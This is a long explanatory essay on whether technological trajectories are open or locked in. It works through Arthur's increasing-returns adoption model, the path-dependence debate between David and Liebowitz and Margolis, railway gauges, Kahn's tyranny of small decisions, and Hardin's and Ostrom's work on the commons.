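# Can Humanity Still Change the Course of Technology, or Is It Locked In?

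## What it means for a technological path to be open or locked in

A technological trajectory is the sequence of technologies that a society develops and adopts, including the designs and uses that prevail. Scholars have argued for generations about how much of that sequence people choose. At one extreme is the view that humanity can set its course, like the captain of a ship. Researchers who study the politics of technology are closest to this view. Leach (2022), for example, argues in *Pathways to Sustainability* that technical change always has a direction and that power and politics help to set it. At the other extreme is the view that humanity is like a stream running down to a valley floor, and that barriers can slow it but never keep it from getting there. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this view in *The future of AI is already written*, and they have a stake in it as founders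 of Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs.

### The terms, with a railway as the example

The rails on more than half of the world's railway routes lie 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to George Stephenson, an English engineer who had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle. Stephenson kept the tramways' gauge when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers since then have mostly preferred a broader gauge. But a new line benefits from matching the lines it joins, and a railway that replaces worn-out wagons needs wheels that fit its existing track, so the tramway gauge remained in use after all the original equipment was gone.

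This is path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Nobody could work out today's gauge from today's locomotives and traffic alone. The outcome was also contingent, meaning it could easily have been different, since Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. His choice spread through increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to become more attractive as more people adopt it. The result is lock-in, a state in which one option prevails and leaving it is very costly or unlikely, even if a better one exists.

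Paul David, the economist who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence, later gave stricter definitions. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as a random process that is not ergodic, which means its long-run odds depend on its history. In an ergodic process, the long-run odds of each outcome are the same from any starting point. Lock-in happens when a system enters a "trapping region" around a stable resting point. The system cannot leave that region without an outside shock or a change in the underlying rules. The resting point may be the best one available, or one that everyone would have paid to avoid.

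Lock-in is not necessarily a bad outcome, and it does not require path dependence. Jean-Philippe Vergne points out in *Chance and necessity revisited* that a process can lock in without chance having picked the winner. If every early adopter prefers the same option, that option would win every time history was rerun, and it then becomes as hard to displace as one that won by chance.

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course, which human choice can hardly alter, so the path was never open. Lock-in through path dependence instead means that the path was once open but has since closed, which makes the early period the important one. People who hold these two views may describe the present in nearly the same words and still disagree completely about what to do with a new technology.

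### Four questions inside one

"Could it have gone differently?" combines at least four questions: whether a technology appears at all, when it appears, which design wins, and how people use it and who benefits. Nuclear energy shows how much the answers can differ.

The determinist has a good case that the atomic bomb would eventually appear. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, observed that nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700 because the knowledge was missing. Once physicists had that knowledge, a weapon of unmatched power was always going to tempt some government. The date looks much less fixed. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts how a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 warned President Roosevelt of German work on uranium and led in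 time to the Manhattan Project. It also notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the fear that changed the bomb's timing proved largely mistaken.

The design of civilian reactors depended to a surprising degree on circumstance. Puffert summarises the economist Robin Cowan's argument that the "light-water" reactor, which engineers adapted from submarine power plants, won because Cold War governments cared more about quickly demonstrating peaceful atomic energy than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineering experience then accumulated around that design. Cowan thought that other designs might have proved better with the same investment, though nobody can now check. The uses of nuclear physics also diverged. Many countries built and kept nuclear weapons, while the United States came close to abandoning new nuclear power.

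A technology can be said to appear when a machine is discovered or when it is put to use, and Heilbroner separates the two. Hero of Alexandria described a working steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. A steam engine that could drive a mill could not be built until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Who benefits from a technology is a separate question, and it may be open when nothing else about the path is. In Leach's example from highland Kenya, a genetically modified crop means one thing to a small farmer and another to a biotechnology firm or a national planner.

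### Degrees of lock-in

Lock-in comes in degrees, which can be measured by the cost of leaving a path and the likelihood that anyone will leave it. Railway gauges show the range. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s but moved to a single standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge for more than half a century, until 1892. India and Australia have made substantial progress toward a common gauge only recently, after more than a century of mixed gauges. Spain still uses a variant gauge, which has become more of a nuisance as its economy has joined the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost has so far ruled out conversion. Puffert finds that costly mixtures of gauges survived where a regional network had grown large before anyone saw the value of a common standard.

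In the weakest form of lock-in, a factory, for example, keeps an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, and the effect ends when the machine wears out. Lock-in is far stronger where parts must fit one another, because owners never replace all the parts at once and each new part must fit the old ones that remain.

### Unable to leave, or able and staying

A person may stay on a path because no affordable exit exists, or because one exists and nobody takes it. In the second case, David describes people who are content to go on doing something although they would all be happier doing something else, provided that everyone else switched too. Each of them is acting sensibly, but they are in a collective trap, a situation in which each person's best choice, given what others do, leaves nearly everyone worse off. They can escape only by switching together.

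British coal wagons were stuck in this way for decades. Railways hauled coal in small, badly maintained wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. According to the historian Peter Scott, whose figures Puffert reports, larger modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent, with a return to society of about 24 percent a year. But a railway saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law obliged it either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. After the Second World War the state nationalised the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared. Before that, the companies were practically unable to replace them, but Parliament could have made it possible.

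Whether a path is locked in depends on who is trying to change it. David makes the same point against critics who treat an error as real only if people could profitably repair it. He argues that public action could fix some errors that private bargaining may not. Public action may still not be worth its cost, and Scott did not settle that question for the wagons.

### Where people stand

Strong determinism holds that technology can develop along only one main path. Heilbroner wrote of "one and only one grand avenue of advance" in production technology, and he offered three kinds of support: several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead of its era, and experts can forecast its broad direction. He thought two constraints explained this pattern, the stock of knowledge and industry's skill in making things. But he said his evidence was not proof,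 limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and preferred "soft determinism" for the effect of machines on social life. Barnett and colleagues go further and expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Yet they too allow that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, so even the strong version leaves some choice over "when" and "how".

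The middle position accepts path dependence but looks for periods when it is easier to change course. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy argues that policy can probably shift the timing, sequence and details of technologies a good deal, while the major paradigms tend to turn up eventually. He borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a wholly different result, but Clancy expects a partly different one for technology, because the useful part of the vast space of possible inventions may be small and because human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. On this view early action matters most, and *The Challenge of Path Dependency and the Need for Anticipatory Governance*, a talk at the American science-policy centre CSPO, calls for assessing technologies before they become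 established. Opportunities to change course can also return. David's example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulated American telephone system, a system that ended with the break-up of AT&T.

Others, chiefly the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, trust markets to correct mistakes. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* sorts path dependence by how much harm it does. Sometimes an early choice lasts and does no harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left and does so for life. Sometimes it turns out badly, but nobody could have known. They see a real market failure only when people knew of a better, feasible option and still missed it. They think this is rare, because anyone who spots the waste can make money by ending it. The maker of a better product, for example, can sell below cost at first and recover the loss later. This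 argument works best where somebody owns the better option, but nobody owned a railway gauge. David adds that their test treats the cost of switching as given, when that cost may itself result from the earlier wrong choice.

On a darker view, sensible adaptations are themselves what trap people. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) identifies 14 global "traps" that each began as a useful adaptation. For example, doctors and farmers came to rely on antibiotics, each new drug class invited further use, resistance spread unnoticed, and health systems now cannot do without the drugs. The researchers judge that 12 of the 14 traps could be in an advanced phase, and that 45 percent of the interactions between traps make matters worse while 3 percent dampen them. The Consilience Project's *Seeing the Bigger Picture* describes a similar pattern with artificial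 fertiliser, which fed many more people but damaged health and the biosphere. The percentages deserve little weight, because ten of the paper's authors proposed the initial traps, three of them led the scoring, and the team calls the result a first step. The mechanism is more persuasive than the count, and it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or wicked. The researchers don't think escape is impossible, and they end with the capacities that societies would need to get out.

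### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Proving that a technological path was inevitable would require rerunning history. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concedes this in *Progression of the Inevitable*, though he believes in inevitability. Every kind of evidence only partly substitutes for a rerun, and each helps answer some of the four questions more than others.

Mathematical models can simulate the history of a technology thousands of times. They can show that, under certain assumptions about increasing returns, small early events are enough to decide which design wins, but they cannot show that any real industry met those assumptions. Similarly, arguments from incentives explain why people who dislike an outcome keep producing it, but not whether a law, a price or a new habit could change the incentives.

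Case histories examine real industries, mostly on the question of design, but each history happened only once. Vergne gives the example of twenty buyers in a row choosing the same product. A fair coin could produce that run, but a clever seller is the more natural explanation. Observation alone will rarely show that chance determined the path, so Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, urge scholars to move from historical cases to simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies. Experiments with groups of volunteers can be repeated, and they can locate a tipping point, the share of adopters beyond which a change spreads by itself. However, the stakes are small, and the groups have no factories to replace.

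Records of invention provide evidence about whether and when a technology appears. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding, suggests that the next step was within reach of many. It is much weaker evidence that the world had to reach the point where that step came next, since the inventors usually shared the same science, and it is almost no evidence about how a technology will be used. Natural experiments compare places hit by a war or other temporary shock with places that were spared, so they can show whether a temporary push changes a path permanently. Their findings apply to shocks of that kind and size.

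Physical measurements show how much the equipment people have already built could shape the future. Committed emissions, for instance, are the carbon dioxide that this equipment will release if it runs for its normal lifetime, and people decide whether it does. Past bans and reversals test determinism most directly, because one lasting refusal of a powerful technology would count heavily against it. But a determinist can reply that the technology had good substitutes or that the refusal is only a delay, and if the ban is recent, no one can yet rule out a delay. This uncertainty is greater for artificial intelligence, because its design and uses are still changing. The evidence can show who is steering it now and with what effect so far, but not yet whether it will become locked in.

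## Mathematical models of lock-in

In 1890 the British economist Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which every firm's costs fall as it grows. He concluded that the whole market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be, and economists added little for most of a century. W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford University, found a way to study the problem in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He treated the growth of a market as a sequence of chance events and worked out their combined effect.

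Arthur's opening illustration is an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone adopts it. A dog running into the road might decide which side wins. Four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations since then.

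### Arthur's model, step by step

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one, and nobody owns either of them. People come to the market one at a time, each when their old equipment breaks, so they can't wait to see what others do. Each picks A or B and keeps it for good. Type R adopters prefer A and type S adopters prefer B. The two types are equally common, but nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive. That order is the only random element in the model, and it represents all the small events that an observer of a real market would miss.

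Both technologies have increasing returns, either because makers learn from experience or because users gain from matching one another. In the numbers Arthur used in 1989, type R values A at 10 and B at 8, type S values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. If *a* people already have A and *b* people already have B, the choices are:

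- Type R gets 10 + 0.1*a* from A, or 8 + 0.1*b* from B.
- Type S gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A, or 10 + 0.1*b* from B.

While the technologies are roughly level, people follow their own taste. A's lead, *a* − *b*, rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives. It follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on tosses of a fair coin.

The walk ends when one technology's lead outweighs taste. A type S newcomer does better with A once A's lead exceeds 20. (At exactly 20 the options tie, and the example assumes that people then follow their taste.) At a lead of 21, A is worth 0.1 more than B to an S newcomer, so the newcomer chooses A. The lead rises to 22, and the next S has even more reason to choose A. Type R adopters already prefer A, so from then on every arrival chooses A. If B gets 21 ahead, every arrival chooses B.

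One of these two things eventually happens with probability one, after 441 adopters on average. When the lead is *d*, the next arrival makes it either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the squares of those two numbers average *d*² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by one per arrival, on average, and the race ends when it reaches 21², or 441. About half of runs end within 335 arrivals, and roughly one in ten lasts beyond 900. If this market were replayed many times with the same mix of people and the same two technologies, A would win about half the replays and B the other half.

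Without increasing returns, the market does not lock in, and the effects of early accidents fade. If the bonus for popularity is zero, people always follow their own tastes and the market approaches an even split. The split is also even if popularity makes a technology worse, because people turn to whichever option is behind. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites are taken.

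How long the race stays open depends heavily on the size of the bonus. If each adopter added 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of 3 would settle the race, which would take 9 arrivals on average, while a bonus of 0.01 would leave it open for about 40,000. The share of each type among arrivals matters even more for which technology wins. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix on the mathematics, gives a formula by which A wins about 70 percent of runs if 51 percent of arrivals are type R, and more than 98 percent if 55 percent are. How strongly each type prefers its technology matters less. If type R adopters valued B at only 6, A would win about two runs in three. Small accidents therefore determine the winner only when early demand is close to evenly divided.

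### What it costs to change the winner

Suppose a government learns something bad about A and offers newcomers money to choose B. A type R newcomer who takes B gives up 2 in taste and another 0.1 for every adopter by which A leads. A type S newcomer needs no payment until A's lead passes 20. The payment has to be slightly more than these amounts:

| A's lead | To win a type R newcomer for B | To win a type S newcomer for B |
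|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | nothing |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 200 | 22 | 18 |

Each payment changes one person's choice, so to reopen the contest the government has to keep paying until the lead falls to 20. If half the newcomers are of each type, closing a lead of 100 means paying 80 newcomers in a row a total of about 484. Closing a lead of 200 means paying 180 newcomers a total of about 1,990, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples the bill. A real government might have to pay more, since the people who already own A may have to replace it.

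Arthur took this as a warning to governments that want to keep two technologies, such as road and rail, in balance. A small subsidy to the lagging technology will not revive it, and a large one can swing the whole market and drive out the former winner.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Arthur's model represents the rising cost of change mathematically but leaves out the early ignorance, because his adopters know exactly what each option offers when they choose. Robin Cowan, the economist who studied reactor designs, added that ignorance in a 1991 model. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe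 it, each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces doubt about its merit, and the market can settle on the worse of two technologies.

David wants governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers would, and to pay for better information before anyone makes a commitment that is hard to undo, rather than pick winners. In the worked example, keeping options open takes very little subsidy. A government could leave the market alone until one technology led by 20 and the next newcomer was about to extend the lead, then pay that person just over 4 to choose the other. It would have to do so about once in every 80 arrivals. A larger but less visible loss comes from keeping the market divided. After a thousand arrivals, a newcomer gets a bonus of about 50 in an evenly divided market, compared with about 100 in a unified one. David accepts that the present generation loses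 something by waiting, and he makes the right moment to stop depend on how fast people are learning.

### When everyone is alike and everyone chooses the worse option

In the contest between types R and S, neither winner is better for everybody. Arthur's 1989 article also has an example in which all adopters are identical, and Puffert reproduces its payoffs:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
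|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4, and the next does the same. By the time thirty people have adopted A, its payoff has risen to 13, while B's is still 4 because nobody has adopted it. Nobody ever adopts B, although with equal numbers of adopters its payoff would match A's at thirty and exceed it after that.

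If payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 in total, and a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which does not fit the table.) B's running total exceeds A's only after the seventieth adopter. B's early adopters would have had to accept lower payoffs to benefit later ones, and nobody in the model has a reason to do that. Chance plays no part, since every replay ends with A. The model therefore shows lock-in without path dependence, the possibility that Vergne pointed out.

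### Why existing users stay

Arthur's models explain why newcomers adopt the leading technology. Paul David asked why a whole system persists even after its equipment has worn out. Puffert lists the three conditions David gave in the 1980s: technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts must fit one another, as wheels must fit track; increasing returns to the use of a common technique; and investment in machines or skills that people cannot easily reverse. Irreversible investment makes switching expensive. The first two conditions make it hard to switch gradually, because a lone switcher is no longer compatible with anyone else, and hard to switch all at once, because so many people would have to agree.

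These conditions also apply outside engineering. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. He also argued that an organisation's codes and channels of communication resemble long-lasting machinery. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, see something similar in digital technology, whose complexity produces "ratchet effects" that individuals find hard to reverse. David's list covers cases that Arthur's bonus does not, such as the British coal wagons, where the main obstacles were interlocking equipment and divided ownership.

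### The three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that lock-in can follow from Arthur's assumptions but dispute that it shows market failure. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, ranging from harmless cases to avoidable inefficiencies.

The contest between types R and S is first-degree because the early choice lasts but no alternative would have been better overall. The market of identical adopters would be second-degree if nobody foresaw how good B would become. It would be third-degree if investors or adopters could see the whole payoff table and the market still settled on A.

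A third-degree case, the only kind that Liebowitz and Margolis count as a market failure, requires a better path that was both known and feasible. Feasibility includes the costs of negotiating, persuading people and changing institutions, so a path that would be better but costs too much to arrange does not qualify. Somebody must also know that B is better yet find no way to profit from knowing it, while the adopters know only their own immediate payoff.

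They also find a gap in the example of identical adopters. If payoffs rise with every adopter and early adopters never share in the later gains, anyone who understands the table will wait for others to go first, and nobody will adopt anything. So someone must give people a reason to go first, as a landowner does by offering early tenants cheap leases in the hope of higher rents later. Such incentives can also steer the market to the better option. Arthur avoids this problem by assuming that people must choose when their old equipment breaks. That is reasonable for a farmer whose only tractor has died, but less so for a company deciding when to modernise.

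### David's reply

David answers that the third degree, taken strictly, is close to empty. It describes people who would all gain by moving, even after the costs of the move, and who know it. Rational people would already have left such a situation, so the third degree is rare by definition. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that this is their own conclusion. But then they have shown only that people seldom ignore a gain they can see and reach, which doesn't establish that the path was a good one.

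He also objects that the degrees classify outcomes, whereas path dependence is a property of processes. A company that buys a machine just before a better one appears has made a second-degree mistake. But the machine will wear out, and the long-run outcome will be the same as if the company had waited, so the process is not path-dependent in David's sense.

David objects that the critics treat the cost of escape as given, and the steering costs show why this matters. Suppose A leads by 100 and a switch to B would be worth 300 to society. Reopening the contest costs about 484, so by the critics' test staying with A is efficient. David would count part of that 484 as a loss that the path itself created, since a few payments of 2 to 4 could have kept B in the race earlier.

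Perhaps David's most useful point is his explanation of why glaring examples of lock-in are hard to find. People patch a bad choice rather than let it get worse, which keeps the visible loss small but leaves the original choice in place. As the year 2000 approached, for example, companies repaired old software that threatened to malfunction at the change of date. Such repairs are partly productive investment, but David also sees them as the postponed cost of earlier, hasty decisions.

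Puffert thinks the cases that interest proponents mostly involve imperfect foresight, which makes them second-degree. He notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow made much the same point in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, where he wrote that the models apply when people form expectations from limited information. Second-degree cases give critics of markets less to object to, because nobody is to blame for them. They still show that technology could have taken another course, since a better path existed and different early events could have led to it.

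### What happens when the assumptions change

Arthur's adopters look only at the present. Suppose instead that each user's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, as it does with a telephone network. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if a large group of buyers all know the payoff table, and know that the others know it, then everyone choosing B is a stable outcome. Everyone choosing A is also stable, because a lone buyer of B would get only about 4. The outcome therefore depends on what each buyer expects the others to do. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) asked whether history or self-fulfilling expectations determine which long-run outcome occurs in a simple trade model that has more than one.

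Arthur suspected that expectations usually strengthen lock-in, since a belief about which technology will win can come true even if it has little basis. *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011), by contrast, describes a model in which no technology can dominate in the long run, whether or not the rivals are compatible. In this model, overlapping generations of users benefit from a technology throughout their lives, and random variation in payoffs leads them to settle on a single expectation. Foresight can therefore strengthen or eliminate lock-in, depending on how people form their expectations.

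Ownership has a clearer effect. Suppose that, in the market of identical adopters, somebody owns the patent on B and nobody owns A. The owner pays each of the first ten adopters 6 to cover the gap between B's payoff of 4 and A's payoff of 10. A still has no users, so its payoff stays at 10, but B's rises to 7, and the next ten adopters need only 3 each. After that B matches A without a subsidy and soon passes it. The subsidies cost 90 in total, which the owner can recover many times over from later buyers. If both technologies have owners, B's owner can still afford to bid more, because B will create more value in total.

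Even so, owners who compete on price do not always choose the best technology. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, modelled a firm that suffers disruption when it adopts a new technology and must learn it by serving customers. Its rival, seeking future profits, may win the customers from whom the firm would have learned, so the firm can pass up a technology that would have left everybody better off. The firm also tends to favour technologies that pay off early over ones that are worth more to society. In their model, more competition leads the firm to adopt more technologies.

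Converters between standards weaken lock-in by letting users of one technology benefit from users of the other. Arthur noted that the switching points remain when the value of one technology depends partly on how many people use its rival. But a converter does move them. If it passes on half of the bonus in the worked example, the lead that locks the market rises from 21 to 41, and the average wait from 441 adopters to 1,681. With a perfect converter, everyone gets the full bonus either way, so people follow their taste and neither technology ever wins outright. David gives the example of Thomas Edison, who built his electrical business on direct current and did not foresee an efficient converter that would link it to distant customers through alternating-current networks. Converters help where the bonus comes from compatibility but do little where it comes from engineers' long experience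 with one design.

The most important assumption may be that the bonus keeps growing. Arthur observed that both technologies can survive if learning eventually runs out and payoffs level off. If each technology's bonus in the worked example stops growing after its thirtieth adopter, one technology can lock in only by getting 21 adopters ahead while the other has fewer than ten. That happens in fewer than two runs out of a thousand.

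### Possible, but not shown to be common

The models prove that people who each choose sensibly can settle on a design that serves them badly, and that a correction can be cheap early but expensive later. How often this happens depends on how evenly early demand was divided, how long the bonus from wider adoption kept growing, and whether anyone owned the losing option and could see its promise, all of which vary by industry. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to run into diminishing returns and share the market. Liebowitz and Margolis say the theory shows that lock-in is possible, but that evidence must establish whether it has happened. David, who disagrees with them on most other points, also says that only empirical work can establish how much of economic change is path-dependent.

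The models also leave out the earlier stages of a technology's history. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, distinguishes three points at which the history of technology could have turned out differently: whether people acquire the necessary knowledge of nature, whether they turn it into a technique, and whether they select that technique from those on offer. Arthur's adopters face only the third, because A and B both exist when the first adopter arrives. The models therefore bear on which design prevails, but hardly at all on whether a technology appears.

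The models do make one prediction historians can investigate. Arthur reasoned that if increasing returns are common, the past should contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that would have done as well as the winners, or better, with equal development. The typewriter keyboard is the most famous candidate, though a disputed one, and laboratory groups offer another kind of test. But a losing technology's potential is hard to measure because it did not get equal development. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of the electric car, which might have had far better batteries if makers had kept building it from 1900 onwards. They say nobody can prove or disprove this.

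## Arguments that everyday self-interest sets a harmful course

The adopters in Arthur's models harm one another only through the order in which they happen to adopt a technology. An older argument, which does not depend on chance or increasing returns, holds that people who commute, farm, shop and run businesses for ordinary reasons can together set a course that none of them chose and most dislike.

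### The railway nobody voted to close

In the 1950s one passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers. People went by car, bus or plane when they could, so the line earned too little, and the company closed it in May 1959, to commuters' dismay. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells this story from Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, Kahn (1966) blamed neither the travellers nor the company.

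The trouble was that travellers and the company made decisions of different sizes. A traveller decides about one trip, while the company decides once, for years ahead, whether to keep the line, based on the total number of trips. If a hundred customers each choose *x*, the market delivers *X*, which is a hundred times *x*. But nobody asked those customers whether they wanted *X*, and Kahn saw no reason to assume they would have voted for it.

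Ticket sales did not reflect the value of having a train that would run in a blizzard. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 residents would each pay $20 a year to keep that option and that the line loses $12,000 a year. Keeping the line is then worth $8,000 a year more than it costs. But the company sells journeys, so a resident who drives in summer and takes the train twice in January pays for just two. Voluntary subscriptions would probably fail too, since each resident would do best by letting the others pay. A vote on a levy of $12 each, enough to cover the loss, would pass. Living Economics, a teaching site, concludes from Kahn's argument that markets offer people small decisions and that only a government can put the big one to voters, though special interests or poor foresight often prevent this.

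Ithaca's residents may not have valued the train that much. Dismay at a closure is weak evidence of what people would have paid to prevent it.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared, one small tract at a time, without anyone planning it. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water into Everglades National Park and made its fires hotter.

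Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes, though he cited no poll. State laws offer some support for his view, since Massachusetts passed a law to protect its coastal wetlands in 1963 and Connecticut did so in 1969. When legislators considered the marshes as a whole, they reached a different result from the many small decisions before them, but much of the marsh had already gone. Odum expected such delays to continue because planners find it easier to rule on one tract than on a whole coast, and scientists win grants and tenure by solving small problems.

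### Hardin's pasture in numbers

Kahn's travellers lost something they liked, while the herdsmen in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) destroy what they live on. Garrett Hardin, a biologist, asked his readers to picture a pasture open to all. For centuries war, poaching and disease keep the herds small enough for the pasture to support. Then life becomes more stable, and each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He would keep the whole profit while everyone shared the damage from overgrazing, so he adds the animal. The others do the same, until the pasture fails.

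Suppose each of 1,000 people can do something that gives them a gain of 1 but does 5 of harm, spread evenly across the group. Each person who acts bears 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 of the harm they cause, so they come out 0.995 ahead whatever the others do. All 1,000 therefore act if they follow self-interest. Each then bears 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 of harm and, after the gain of 1, ends up 4 worse off than if nobody had acted.

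| How many people act | Result for each who acts | Result for each who abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.995 | −0.005 |
| 100 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 200 | 0 | −1 |
| 500 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 999 | −3.995 | −4.995 |
| 1,000 | −4 | (nobody) |

The practice harms the group from the first act, but until 200 people have taken it up, those who do it are better off than before it existed, so to them it looks like progress. Once they too are worse off, anyone who stops alone loses another 0.995. Someone who would prefer a world without a particular social media app, but would lose too much by being the only one to leave it, is in much the same position.

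A smaller group, a penalty or a pact could end the trap. In a group of four, each person bears 1.25 of the harm from their own act, which outweighs the gain of 1, so nobody acts. In the group of 1,000, a charge of 1 on each act is enough to deter it. If wardens catch only one offender in ten, a fine of 10 has the same effect. A pact can work without everyone joining. If 201 people bind one another to abstain, each gives up a gain of 1 but avoids 1.005 in harm, so members are better off even if the other 799 carry on. With 600 members, each is better off by 2. However, any member who cheats still gains 0.995, which weakens the pact.

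Hardin thought the outcome was within human control. He doubted that users would restrain themselves voluntarily, so he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules such as taxes that people vote to impose on themselves.

### Communities that govern their own commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, in some places for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a personal reason to check. At Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best spots, their cooperative spent about ten years working out a rota. The fishers drew lots for named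 sites each September and then moved one site along every day, so that each had a turn at the good places. The fisher whose turn it was would notice anyone who came to the site on the wrong day.

Ostrom drew up eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements shared:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
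- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments leave the users free to organise.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, bodies at several levels share the work.

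The failures in Ostrom's collection, including two other Turkish fisheries, lacked most of these. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* makes a distinction that Hardin missed. A resource open to anyone may collapse from overuse, but communities that regulate access have often avoided collapse. Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing this.

The low penalties are surprising because, by the arithmetic above, an occasional small fine should deter nobody. Ostrom argued that people will keep a rule if they are confident that most others do, and that monitoring gives them this confidence. The example's assumption of pure selfishness therefore fits some settings better than others.

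Elinor Ostrom's evidence disproves the claim that a shared resource must end in ruin, but it is less useful for judging the course of world technology. She studied small cases, each with about 50 to 15,000 users in a single country. She chose them because they were informative, so they can't show how often shared management succeeds. Several of her conditions for success are hard to meet for a technology that everyone on Earth can use. Nobody can exclude outsiders, many of the people who bear the harm are not yet born, and a government that monitors its own factories may not be able to monitor another country's.

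### When rivals gain from what a society refuses

Even a village that limits its herds may have neighbours who don't. If the neighbours grow richer and more numerous, they can take the pasture. The physicist Tom Murphy builds on this in *The Ride of Our Lives*, an essay on his blog, Do the Math. A tribe with fire could cook food that others couldn't eat, keep warm, drive out game and burn its enemies' land. Farmers had surplus food, larger numbers and full-time soldiers. Groups that declined fire or farming lost their land or disappeared, so every society that remains uses them, whether or not its ancestors debated the choice. Daniel Schmachtenberger, whom Murphy credits with much of the idea, calls such technologies "obligate".

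Murphy compares history to a raft trip. At first people could step between raft and shore. Then other streams joined, the current sped up, and people on the bank fell too far behind to matter. He sees a waterfall downstream, which represents the collapse of the ecosystems that growth has used up. He concedes history could have differed in its details, but thinks whoever mastered fire, farming and fossil fuels was bound to prevail.

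A practice can win out without being good for the people who adopt it. In Do the Math's *Our Time on the River*, Murphy notes that farming tended to mean more work than foraging and left people more exposed to famine, because a bad year for one staple crop could ruin them. But it fed more people from the same land. The surplus then had to be guarded and someone had to pay the guards, and Murphy traces property, class and the state back to that first step. Selection among groups favours numbers and power, and members' wellbeing matters only as far as it adds to these.

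Murphy's evidence that people were compelled to farm is that farming arose independently in several parts of the world once the climate had settled. This shows that many peoples found farming worthwhile, but not that they had to do it, and foragers survived for thousands of years in places that farmers didn't want. The argument can also become circular. If "obligate" just means "whatever spread", no historical evidence could count against the claim, so the argument needs a measure of competitive pressure that doesn't depend on the outcome.

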